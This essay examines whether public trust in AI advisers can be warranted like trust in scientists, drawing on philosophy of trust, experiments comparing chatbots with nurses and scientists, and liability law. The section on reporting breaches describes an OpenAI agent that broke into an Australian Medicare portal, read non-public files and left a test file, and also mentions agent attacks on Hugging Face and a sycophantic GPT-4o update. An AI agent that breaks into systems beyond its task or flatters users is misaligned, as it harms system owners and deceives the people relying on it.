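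But the plaques the neuroradiologist points to are evidence of the disease as well as an explanation of her opinion. They are evidence whatever actually led her to that opinion, and another specialist can examine them. A highlighted patch of a scan is evidence about the program, and it is evidence about the patient only if doctors already recognise what the patch shows as a sign of disease. Software can therefore give the kind of reason Koskinen wants in some cases but not in others.

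This distinction makes chatbots look better than image classifiers in one respect. When the chatbot's answer is that the trials of the capsules were small and that manufacturers paid for most of them, a statistician can check this by looking up the trials, without needing to know how the model produced the answer. Koskinen's problem is most acute when an opaque system's output is the only evidence for a claim. But the man still needs someone to check the trials for him. LLMs also sometimes produce a plausible explanation for an answer already fixed, as Marchal and colleagues note, so the reasons they give may not be good ones.

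Peters thinks the developers of an AI system deserve trust only if they make sure that it is accurate, that AI experts have verified it, that scientists in the field helped design it, that people monitor and constrain it, and that its explanations are understandable and reasonably faithful. He admits that current explanation methods may be far from meeting the last condition, and he treats trust as a matter of degree. A company with a general chatbot would have to meet these conditions for nutrition, tax and every other subject.

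A professional who uses the system could be the responsible party instead. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a familiar tool can become part of a person's own thinking, so that they need not monitor it any more than they monitor their memory. Koskinen objects that scientists do not treat memory so casually in their work. Historians, for example, know how recollection fails and do not accept it as evidence without question. In medicine, Funer describes a physician who remains responsible for diagnosis and treatment but has little or no insight into how the system reached its recommendation. She can refuse the recommendation or order another test. Someone using a chatbot at home has no such professional between them and the answer.

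### What an institution can add

Laypeople usually can't judge individual experts, so they place much of their trust in institutions. Klincewicz's *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* uses Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus's account of warranted trust in scientific testimony. On this account, the scientist must believe what she says and say it honestly, and it must come from reliable research that she carried out. The member of the public must take her word as a strong reason to believe it and have good grounds for thinking the research was reliable and the report honest.

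Klincewicz argues that trust in medicine needs something more. Following the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes, he describes an implicit contract in which the public lets doctors cut bodies and administer poisons on condition that they seek and deserve its trust. Patients expect a doctor to care whether they get better, which nobody expects of a scientist reporting a result. That expectation also protects medicine when treatment fails, because a patient who believes the doctor cared can accept that nothing could be done. A patient who sees medicine as a repair service has more reason to blame it.

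Klincewicz predicts that this extra layer will wear away as patients deal more with software and less with doctors. People would then have to judge medical advice as they judge scientific testimony, by whether it is honest and well founded. Trust in medicine would become vulnerable to the things that damage trust in science, such as the discovery that many published findings do not replicate. If he is right, the scientist is a better model for medical AI than the doctor. This affects how to interpret experiments in which the human adviser is a doctor, because people may trust the doctor partly for a kind of care they never expected from scientists.

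He also thinks some of the anger over failures will fall on the platform and on medicine as an institution. One remedy he favours is a right to contest, which would let patients demand an adequate explanation of any medical decision about them. If no explanation came, the decision would be legally and ethically suspect. Someone would have to answer the complaint whether or not the patient understood the algorithm.

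Marchal and colleagues at Google make the most detailed proposal for building similar support around AI. They focus on what they call epistemic agents, AI systems that pursue knowledge without continuous human input and shape what others come to believe. Like Koskinen, they start from Hardwig's point that everyone depends on others for knowledge. They accept that trustworthiness has a moral side, and they translate it into three requirements for an AI system.

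| Requirement | What the system should do | Weaknesses that Marchal and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrable competence | Pass expert-supervised tests in each field before wide release, and keep its knowledge up to date | Models often confuse fact, inference, opinion and speculation |
| Falsifiability | Show its sources, tools and weighing of evidence, and state what would overturn its conclusion | Explanations can be plausible without being the real reasons |
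| Epistemically virtuous behaviour | Avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views | Honest behaviour is limited and brittle, and models tend to be overconfident |

On the virtues, they hold that if a system reliably behaves like an honest person, it serves the same function, whatever its internal states. Baier would call this reliance, because it depends on dependable habits and not on good will. People expect an honest scientist to stay honest in new situations because they believe she cares about the truth. If a system's honesty consists only in its behaviour, people have evidence of it only in the kinds of situation they have observed, and the researchers themselves call that behaviour brittle.

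They look beyond the system's own behaviour and say that AI will need its own supporting institutions, because human experts owe part of their credibility to peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. Much of their proposal concerns record-keeping. AI agents would carry secure credentials that might name their developer, version and main training data, and shared protocols would log what one agent asked another and how it answered. These records would help investigators trace a false claim to its origin, but would not by themselves penalise anyone for it. Credentials and logs can therefore replace science's record-keeping more easily than its penalties.

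### Whether a company can be the accountable party

Public deference to AI needs an accountable party unless people can learn that a system is reliable without taking anyone's word for it. Laypeople mostly cannot, since even test results reach them through people who may be careless or dishonest. The necessary trust view is therefore right about the public even if Machery is right about scientists. But an independent body that tested the system and staked its reputation on the results could be the accountable party, instead of the system or its maker.

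The company that makes an AI system is the obvious candidate for trust in place of the system itself, and it has some of the features that trust requires. It chose the training data, it can monitor and withdraw the product, and a court can order it to pay. People commonly trust or distrust organisations, and Machery includes universities and the US Senate among the things people can trust. Philosophers disagree about whether groups are agents in the full sense, but that seems less important here than whether the company can give reasons and be penalised.

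The company can say that answers of this kind are usually right, but it cannot vouch for a particular answer. On the account Klincewicz uses, the source must believe what it says. The nutrition scientist believes the capsules are a waste of money. Nobody at the company has a belief about what the chatbot told the man that evening, because nobody there saw the answer. The scientist's university has not considered the question either, but it employs someone who has.

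For some products that is enough. Doctors prescribe lithium, although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials have shown how often it helps and harms. A drug company cannot explain every patient's reaction, but it can answer for the rates, and regulators can check them. Drug trials test the same pill that patients will take, however, whereas the chatbot composes a new answer for each person. The company behind it could answer for its accuracy on nutrition questions, as a drug maker does for side effects, if it published error rates for that field, let outsiders verify them and paid when it had misstated them. Without such figures, the company's general assurance gives the man little reason to defer to the chatbot about the capsules.

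## Whether people see good will and honesty in AI

The philosophers who deny that a chatbot can have good will do not claim that the public agrees. The man with the memory capsules may feel that the chatbot has his interests at heart, or may never have wondered about it. Psychologists can still ask whether he judges it by the qualities people look for in scientists, and whether it matters to him that the scientist is a fellow human.

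### Whether people treat AI as something to trust

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) accept in their review of the psychological research, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, that "trust in AI" may be a conceptual mistake, but they argue that people still treat AI systems as social agents. In a preprint they cite, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI system but not of trusting the moon or a number. That is weak evidence that people see good will in AI, because "I trust my bathroom scales" also sounds natural and means only that the scales work.

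The review also distinguishes performance trust, the expectation that a system works reliably, from moral trust, the expectation that it follows moral norms and is sincere. Moral trust only requires people to judge the system as if it had morals, whether or not it does.

In the German focus groups described in *Understanding Trust Determinants in a Live Chat Service on Familial Cancer* (2023), members of the public thought a chatbot was good enough for returning an online order, but said they would accept health advice only from a human. They named the adviser's humanness as a condition of trust, along with ability, benevolence and integrity. They suggested that the service show photographs and short biographies of its advisers to prove they were real people.

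Those people were saying what they would want from a service. When researchers show people advice from an AI system and ask for a rating, the ratings are favourable, though lower than those for a human.

### The same advice from a human and from a machine

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues report one of the few experiments that compare a chatbot directly with a scientist. In February 2024 they asked 1,059 people in Germany to imagine a friend who wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone saw the same answers to the friend's questions, but some read that they came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others that they came from Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt, a scientist who answered questions online.

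The researchers expected respondents to rate the chatbot above the scientist, because people often think of machines as free of personal interests. Instead, the scientist scored 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness on the Muenster inventory and the chatbot 5.11, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Respondents also rated the scientist as more objective. The gap was smaller for the credibility of the information itself, which scored 5.38 when attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when attributed to the chatbot.

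Greussing and colleagues conclude that the scientist's apparent objectivity explains most of his lead over the chatbot. But ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related (a standardised coefficient of 0.85) that respondents may hardly have distinguished them. The researchers also combined the inventory's ratings of skill, honesty and kindness into one trustworthiness score, so their result does not show which of these the chatbot was rated lower on.

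Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, scored competence and benevolence separately, though their human adviser was a nurse, not a scientist. In July 2025 they randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to one of three advisers: a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which they described as not purpose-built for clinical use. Each participant read three conversations, one about whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, one about whether to go to hospital with chest discomfort, and one about whether a woman should freeze her eggs. ChatGPT drafted all the conversations, including the human nurse's replies, and the researchers edited them.

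The table gives the average ratings. The first two rows cover the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations.

| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

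People rated the human nurse higher than the AI nurse, by 0.58 standard deviations on competence and 0.50 on benevolence. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who rated the human nurse would give the higher competence score about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The gap is modest, and both AI advisers scored above the midpoint on both qualities.

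The nurse's lead over the AI nurse was also smaller on whether the patient should follow the advice (about 5% of the scale) than on credibility (10%). The advice itself mattered at least as much as who gave it. Accurate advice that went against common sense, such as eating full-fat dairy and cutting carbohydrates to lower cholesterol, scored 3.12 for credibility, while advice people expected scored 3.46. People rated surprising advice lower whichever of the three advisers gave it, and the drop was larger for chest pain than for diet.

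Landrum and colleagues had expected people to treat training on medical data as a sign of expertise, but the AI nurse scored no higher than ChatGPT on any of the four ratings. Each participant saw only one adviser, so nobody compared the specialist system with the general one. ChatGPT may also have benefited from being familiar, while the AI nurse was new to everyone.

The experiment may exaggerate how much a label matters in daily life, because the researchers excluded participants who could not say which adviser they had read. Greussing and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed a warning about a chatbot's data sources. People who skim a health website may not notice who is advising them either.

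Neither experiment supports the idea that people think machines are more impartial than humans. Landrum and colleagues predicted that participants would see less political bias in the AI advisers' replies about egg freezing. Ratings of bias depended on how the researchers slanted the wording, not on the adviser. This was a weak test, though, since the typical participant saw no political bias in any version.

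### What the word "human" adds

These gaps of half a standard deviation in trust may not be due to shared humanity alone, because the human advisers also had credentials. The nurse was licensed and the scientist was a professor, and both titles imply years of training and an employer who could dismiss them. An experiment could isolate the effect of humanity by adding a person with no qualifications, such as a neighbour who gives the same advice. If people trusted the neighbour no more than the chatbot, the nurse's lead would come from her licence.

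If Klincewicz is right that patients expect a kind of care from medicine that nobody expects from scientists, AI should fare worse in a comparison with a nurse than with a scientist. The gaps in the German and American experiments were similar in size, which does not support this, but the experiments also differed in year, topic and questionnaire.

PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* summarises an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of believing that a chatbot is human. People talked with chatbots about work, health, social life and personal goals, and the researchers introduced one of the bots as a human called Sam. People wrote more to Sam, found the conversation more comforting, and rated Sam as more capable of acting and feeling. So the belief that a human is present has its own effect. But the effect was on how much people confided,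 which is different from believing what Sam told them about a food supplement.

Being human can also count against an adviser. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism using statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Among people who rated the AI nurse, the more sceptical tended to rate it as more competent, with a correlation of 0.18. Scepticism was not associated with higher ratings for ChatGPT or the human nurse. The researchers suggest that sceptics could get medical knowledge from the AI nurse without the medical establishment, but not from ChatGPT, which had not been presented as a medical specialist.

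The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and explained it afterwards, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people. They also write that sceptics thought the human nurse less competent, but the correlation (−0.08) was too weak to distinguish from chance. Sceptics did rate her lower on the benevolence scale (−0.13). If this holds up, people who doubt doctors may doubt their candour more than their skill. The experiment involved no scientists, so it doesn't show whether people who distrust scientists would also turn to a specialist AI system.

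### What the benevolence scores measure

Landrum and colleagues' benevolence scale is mostly about honesty and contains little about kindness. Participants judged whether the adviser was trustworthy or untrustworthy, biased or unbiased, likely to tell the whole story, and likely to separate fact from fiction. The Muenster inventory, which they cite for their scales, measures benevolence with pairs such as considerate and inconsiderate.

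*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) includes a questionnaire about an AI assistant that helps people understand Reddit posts. The questionnaire puts questions about honesty and unbiased information under integrity. Its benevolence questions ask whether the assistant "has my best interests in mind" and is concerned with helping. Comparing benevolence scores from the two studies would therefore mean comparing honesty with helpfulness.

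So the 0.50 gap in the nurse experiment probably means people thought the AI nurse was less candid than the human one. The experiment doesn't show whether they thought it cared less about the patient.

The benevolence scale also had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.66, against 0.84 for competence. Alpha measures how closely a person's answers to the different questions agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low reliability makes a gap between groups look smaller than it is. The standard correction divides the gap by the square root of the reliability, which raises the benevolence gap from 0.50 to about 0.62 and the competence gap from 0.58 to about 0.63. The correction is rough, but the nurse's lead in benevolence may well have been as large as her lead in competence.

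### Competence and honesty before kindness

Researchers have to measure trust alongside these qualities to learn which ones predict it. Lalot and Bertram (2024) did this for an imaginary chatbot called Conversea in *When the bot walks the talk*. After two pilot studies with 313 participants, they showed 1,001 people sample conversations with the chatbot and asked them to imagine using it. They tested a model based on ability, integrity and benevolence, like the one psychologists use for trust between people.

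People who thought the chatbot Conversea was able and honest trusted it more, and people who trusted it more were readier to use it and to tell it personal things. When deciding whether to trust a chatbot, people consider its skill and honesty, as they do with a scientist. *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), an account of the research published by the University of Basel, reports that benevolence mattered less as long as the other two qualities were present.

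Lalot also told Kern that participants attributed these qualities to the chatbot itself and not only to the company behind it. That matters for proposals to make the company accountable, because users judging the chatbot's character would not be looking at the company's conduct.

Lalot and Bertram then changed the chatbot's manner. A personalised version called the user by name and referred to earlier conversations. People rated it as more able, more benevolent and more like a human than the impersonal version, but not significantly more honest, and they did not trust it significantly more. This is better evidence about how benevolence affects trust than a correlation would be, because the researchers raised the perceived benevolence themselves.

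It is puzzling that trust did not rise, because the personalised chatbot also seemed more able, and ability was supposed to lead to trust. Perhaps the gain in ability was too small to affect trust measurably, or perhaps people will not trust a chatbot more until its honesty improves too.

Lalot and Bertram also did not ask the same people the same questions about a human expert. They found that benevolence counted for less than ability and integrity in a chatbot, but showing that it counts for less in a chatbot than in a scientist would require testing both. The wider research is also less clear-cut. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a system's performance predicted trust in algorithms and self-driving cars better than it predicted trust in social robots and chatbots. So although kindness may matter little for a chatbot, its character as a whole still matters more than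 a route planner's does.

Benevolence carries little weight, plausibly because people worry about a source's intentions mainly when they can imagine it wanting something. The man can easily imagine a scientist who owns shares in the maker of a rival capsule. But he may struggle to imagine what a chatbot would want from him, and he may not think of the company that built it.

### Jokes, sympathy and cited sources

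People also seem to find a chatbot honest at moments when good will plays little part. In 2024, communication researchers in Germany scripted a conversation in which a person asks an AI system about nutritional supplements. Some of the AI's answers included jokes and sympathetic remarks, and the others were purely factual. The researchers set the conversation to existing footage of Project Debater, an IBM system, with a synthetic voice for the AI and a human voice for the person. In a laboratory, 36 people watched the nine-and-a-half-minute video and moved a slider between 0 (not trustworthy at all) and 100 (very trustworthy) as they listened.

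The average rating was 66. It fell sharply after each joke, to between 33 and 39, and soon recovered. It peaked after the AI cited sources, qualified a claim, or described the risks of supplements. The AI's first sympathetic remark coincided with a dip to 51, and the other three with no notable change. Some of the 15 viewers the researchers interviewed saw such remarks as stock phrases and ignored them.

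The researchers repeated the exercise online with 503 people chosen to resemble the German population. The average rating was almost the same (67), but ratings fell less. The viewers divided into four groups. The largest, 44% of them, lowered their ratings only slightly after jokes, to about 61 or 62. Another 30% lowered theirs to between 44 and 47. About 7% distrusted the AI from beginning to end. The remaining 18.5% trusted it throughout, did not mind the jokes, and found it more human and sympathetic than the other groups did.

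Warmth has worked better for human science communicators. American researchers have found that humour makes them more likeable and can make them seem more expert. Listeners to a German podcast about the coronavirus praised the virologist Christian Drosten for his empathy. But scientists' jokes can also fail, especially if they are harsh or don't suit the subject, and warm messages can clash with what people expect of a professional.

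The German viewers gave two kinds of reason for disliking the AI's jokes. Some thought joking was unprofessional in a serious conversation about health and said they would expect a scientist or doctor to stick to the facts, an objection that would also apply to a human. Others thought the jokes were fake because a machine that finds nothing funny is only copying people who do, which is an objection specific to AI. Nobody in the study saw a human scientist tell the same jokes, so the ratings cannot show how much each objection contributed. The single slider may have recorded dislike as well as distrust, and the viewers saw no version of the video without jokes.

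The peaks are easier to interpret. Citing sources and admitting risks are signs of honesty in a scientist too, and people appear to credit an AI system for them in the same way, though it is less clear that they should. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite research in which adding an explanation to an AI system's answer raised trust even when the explanation's content was random. They also report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them against the source. When the chatbot names three trials of the capsules, the man may take this as a sign of honesty without finding out whether the trials exist.

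### Whether a human manner brings back a mind

The evidence so far suggests that people want a chatbot to be accurate and candid and care little whether it is kind. But chatbots have become more human in manner, and many now display what looks like thinking. Before answering, a reasoning model generates a chain of thought, which is a set of intermediate steps in ordinary language that helps it get the answer right. Products often show users a summary of these steps, or labels such as "evaluating". A chatbot asked about the capsules might appear to look for trials, doubt one of them, and change its mind.

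Lack and colleagues argue that such displays encourage people to see a mind at work. The text resembles careful human deliberation, so users describe the system as thinking or understanding, although the displayed steps may not match the process that produced the answer. People who see the system as a thinker can imagine letting it make judgements that they would never leave to a calculator.

Lack and colleagues do not claim that anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that are not human, is enough to make people defer. They call it "a vehicle, not a driver". We know that other people have minds, they point out, but we would not ask most of them to calculate the dose of a medicine. People defer to a source they think knows better than they do. With AI, Lack and colleagues think, this belief combines an old idea of machines as precise and objective with the newer impression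 that the system understands what it is told. They cite a study in which some participants, shown an explanation that contradicted known medical facts, said the model must know something they did not.

Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and the studies they cite tested explanations in general more than displayed chains of thought. Research on human-like manner gives their argument mixed support. Lalot and Bertram found that people who see an AI system as more human tend to trust it more, and the German viewers who liked the jokes are an example. But this could be because people who already like AI are quicker to see it as human.

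Experiments that change only the manner of communication can separate these possibilities, and most of those described here found no gain in trust. The personalised Conversea seemed more human but was not more trusted. In another experiment, 606 people watched videos of a first responder consulting a chatbot that spoke either like a person or like a machine, and the way it spoke did not significantly affect their trust. Greussing and colleagues found that an answer seemed more objective when it appeared gradually, as if someone were typing, than when it appeared all at once. But this was true of the scientist's answers as well as the chatbot's, so it does not show that people attributed a mind to the chatbot.

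Those results fit the claim that anthropomorphism does not drive trust, but a human manner may still do harm. People said they were more willing to use the personalised Conversea, and Lalot and Bertram attributed this to its human-like character rather than to trust. Kern adds that seeing a chatbot as human makes people more willing to share personal information with it. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening because it remembers his name may come to depend on it for advice about capsules and much else, while rating its honesty the same as he did at the start.

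## What scientists and AI companies stand to lose by being wrong

People who cannot check an adviser's claims are safer if the adviser stands to lose something by misleading them. This is one reason some philosophers reserve trust for agents who can answer for what they say. The nutrition scientist who advised the man about his memory capsules could damage her name, her university post and her publication record by lying. The chatbot has none of these, but the company that runs it has customers and money to lose, and courts can order it to pay.

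### What a scientist can lose

A scientist who invents results can lose her career. *Financial Costs and Personal Consequences of Research Misconduct Resulting in Retracted Publications* (Stern et al., 2014) examines researchers found guilty of misconduct by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research funded by American public health agencies. After the finding, their output of papers fell by a median of 92%, and their funding dropped sharply. A few offenders go to prison. Dong-Pyou Han of Iowa State University added human antibodies to rabbit blood to make an HIV vaccine appear to work, and in 2015 a federal court sentenced him to 57 months in prison and ordered him to repay $7.2 million.

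Most scientists who commit fraud probably escape punishment. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data. The Office of Research Integrity usually announces no more than a dozen or so findings of misconduct a year. *Nature* counted over 10,000 retracted papers in 2023, a record, and put the retraction rate at roughly two in every 1,000 papers. But most of them came from a single publisher, Hindawi, whose journals had accepted fake papers in bulk, so the total is a poor guide to how often an ordinary scientist is punished for fraud.

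These penalties apply to published research, and mainly to dishonesty. Scientists tolerate honest mistakes, because otherwise few people would publish. Nobody will investigate the nutrition scientist for a casual remark to her friend's uncle about some capsules, but if she was careless, her friend will hear about it and may think less of her. That penalty is mild but quite likely, and no chatbot faces it.

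### What a chatbot's maker can lose

A developer can retrain a chatbot or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Withdrawing the update protected later users, but it did not work as a deterrent like the threat of dismissal, which keeps people honest mostly because they think about it beforehand. Any deterrent therefore has to work on the company, through the law or its reputation.

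The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person need not show that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write them into national law, and some started late. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed similar rules for software and AI in October 2026, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) puts the commission's final report in late 2027, after which the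 government would still have to decide whether to legislate.

If the chatbot had wrongly told the man that the capsules work, and he had bought a year's supply without any improvement in his memory, he would have lost only money, and the directive does not make companies liable for purely financial loss. If the capsules had instead reacted badly with his blood thinner and put him in hospital, that would be personal injury, which the directive does cover, and a court could order the company to hand over evidence if his claim was plausible. But the company could argue that the chatbot's answer is "information", which the directive excludes from its definition of a product, giving the content of e-books and media files as examples. Like the content of an e-book, a chatbot's answer harms people only if they believe it, but the software composes the answer on the spot, so a bad answer might be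 a defect in the software. Judges will have to decide whether the exclusion applies, and how much the directive helps people who take advice from chatbots depends largely on their decision.

The sums are larger under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for breaking duties such as documenting a model and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing serious risks. A company that meets those duties owes no fine if its model gives a false answer about a supplement.

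Courts have already ruled on false statements by chatbots, with mixed results. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had given a journalist a summary of a lawsuit that falsely said Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realized the summary was wrong. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which she thought would stop a reasonable reader from taking the summary as fact.

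If other courts follow the Georgia judge, an AI company can reduce its liability by telling people not to rely on its product, while selling it to people who do. A scientist who warned at every lecture that she might be making things up would soon lose her audience.

### When honesty pays

One inequality captures how a threatened loss works. Suppose a source gains *g* by making a false claim, that others find out with probability *p*, and that the source then loses *L*. On average each false claim brings in *g* and costs *pL*, so honesty pays when

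*pL* > *g*.

If a faked result would earn a nutrition scientist $100,000 and exposure would cost her $2 million in lost earnings, she is better off financially being honest as long as her chance of exposure is above 5%. Because the potential loss is so large, science can deter fraud while catching few of the people who commit it. Most scientists wouldn't fake a result even if nobody could find out, so this calculation matters only for those who would consider it.

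The inequality needs some adjusting to fit a chatbot, because the company decides how much to spend on accuracy, not whether to give the man a false answer. So *g* is the money the company saves by spending less, *p* is the chance that outsiders learn how often the chatbot is wrong, and *L* is the business the company would lose if they did.

A hypothetical example shows why *p* may be small. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, and one in 1,000 is false. If one in 100 recipients of those million false answers notices the error, and one in 100 of those who notice complains in public, there will be 100 complaints a day, on perhaps 100 different subjects. If the company let the error rate double, there would be 200. Few outsiders would notice that errors had doubled, because complaints also rise when the chatbot gains users or newspapers cover it.

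Each complaint about a chatbot also proves very little. One invented data set can end a scientist's career, because honest scientists never invent data. Even the best chatbots give some false answers, so one more hardly counts against any of them. To tell careful companies from careless ones, outsiders need to know how often each company's chatbot gives false answers, and they can't see this because the conversations are private.

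False answers are easier to expose when they are all the same. Suppose 100,000 of the million make one claim, that a certain supplement is safe to take with blood thinners. At the same rate of noticing and complaining, ten people a day will complain about it. A pharmacist or reporter who reads one of the complaints can type in the question and get the same answer, so the company cannot call it a fluke. GPT-4o's flattery was an error of this sort. Users all over the world posted screenshots of it, and OpenAI acted within days. Reputation therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to fix a systematic error than to reduce scattered ones.

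Some systematic errors still stay hidden. A chatbot might slightly overstate the benefits of most supplements, in different words each time. No single answer would look wrong, and nobody could show the slant without collecting thousands of answers and checking them against clinical trials. Such errors should worry people most when the company that owns the chatbot profits from them.

Outside testers can detect differences in error rates that private users can't. A tester who checks 10,000 answers will find about 10 false ones if the rate is one in 1,000 and about 20 if it is two in 1,000. If she reports the higher rate whenever she finds 15 or more, she will be right about nine times in ten, whichever rate is true. Illinois wrote AI audits into law in July 2026, and audits could raise *p*, but only if the auditors count false answers and somebody publishes the count. An audit of a company's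 safety paperwork would not show how often its chatbot is wrong about supplements.

Scientists and AI companies correct their errors differently. A journal that retracts a paper puts a notice on it that later readers can see, though some still cite the work. But when a developer corrects a chatbot, people who already received the wrong answer will learn of the change only if they happen to ask again.

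### A breach that OpenAI had to report itself

An incident in Australia in 2026 gives some idea of how small *p* can be when a failure happens out of sight, although this failure was a break-in rather than a false claim. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

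Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed the breach through documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September they emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

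On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed with a suggestion that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agent had created a small test file on the government's server, and the government apparently didn't notice. A false answer about memory capsules is recorded only in the man's chat history and the company's logs.

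OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, although it could probably have kept quiet. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an American technology company, had already come to light, and Pearlman (2026) writes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the review that followed. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A company already under suspicion has more to fear from a cover-up than one nobody suspects, so the case is weak evidence of how a company with a clean record would handle a breach that outsiders didn't know about.

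So far, almost all the damage to OpenAI has been to its reputation. The company faced weeks of hostile headlines, and at the same hearing Dave Orr of Anthropic, a rival, said that his firm would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend, and Pearlman points out that his presence would have drawn more coverage. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report from November. Federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Nobody has shown whether the breach lost OpenAI any customers. Kwon said the company had to "rebuild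 trust with the Australian people", but the only poll Pearlman cites was taken in August, before the public knew about the breach. It found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

A company that finds a breach will lose some amount *D* by reporting it. If it keeps quiet, it loses a larger amount *H*, but only if someone else finds out, which has probability *p*. The company therefore expects to lose less by reporting when *pH* is greater than *D*. With a 2% chance of discovery, *H* has to be more than 50 times *D*. Heavy penalties for companies that report breaches would make silence more attractive, unless the penalties for silence were far heavier.

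Australia's plans fit this reasoning fairly well. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and promised a regulator that can impose penalties. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, companies would have to report cyber incidents and misbehaviour by their systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged was at their own discretion. A legal duty raises *H*. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which lowers *D*. The planned independent evaluations of AI models might raise *p*. The government intends to bring its bill to parliament in 2027. The duty to report, as ministers have described it, covers break-ins and agents that act against their developers' intentions, but does not obviously cover a chatbot that misinforms people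 about supplements.

### Whether accountability makes people trust

One objection is that public trust may not depend on accountability. Few members of the public could say what happens to a scientist who fakes data, yet most trust scientists. Weak accountability does not seem to put people off chatbots either. In July 2025, two months after the Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, the Americans in Landrum and colleagues' experiment rated ChatGPT above the midpoint of the scale for both competence and benevolence, and hardly any of them can have been thinking about defamation law.

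Sanctions can shape trust in scientists even when people don't think about them. They remove some dishonest scientists and deter others, and supervisors teach students what gets people dismissed. The profession becomes more honest as a result, and the public's opinion of scientists reflects that. People also react when misconduct comes to light. Psychologists in Muenster found that respondents gave lower ratings to a researcher accused of withholding results. A university post is a sign that a scientist is subject to these penalties, whether or not the public knows about them, but a chatbot's fluent prose doesn't show whether its maker would be penalized for a mistake. If the company became liable tomorrow, the prose would be just as fluent and users would believe it just as readily. Accountability can therefore make trust in AI better founded without changing how much people trust it.

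People might still trust a chatbot more if they knew who would answer for its mistakes. A direct test would show all participants the same answer from the same chatbot but tell only half of them that a named company or doctor must pay for any error. The comparison of a nurse with ChatGPT can't replace this test, since the nurse was human and trained as well as accountable. The effect may be small, because people who imagined using the chatbot Conversea attributed honesty and skill to the chatbot itself as well as to the company behind it.

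An experiment on scientists who use AI comes closer, because a person is responsible for the work in every version. Niszczota and Conway (2023), in *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, asked 402 Americans to consider a distinguished senior researcher who hands over part of a project. Half read that the work went to a PhD student with two years' experience, and half that it went to an LLM such as ChatGPT. In both versions the researcher credited the help in the acknowledgments. For each of five stages of research, from finding the idea to analysing the results, participants rated whether handing it over was morally acceptable, whether the scientist should be trusted to oversee future projects, and whether the output would be correct.

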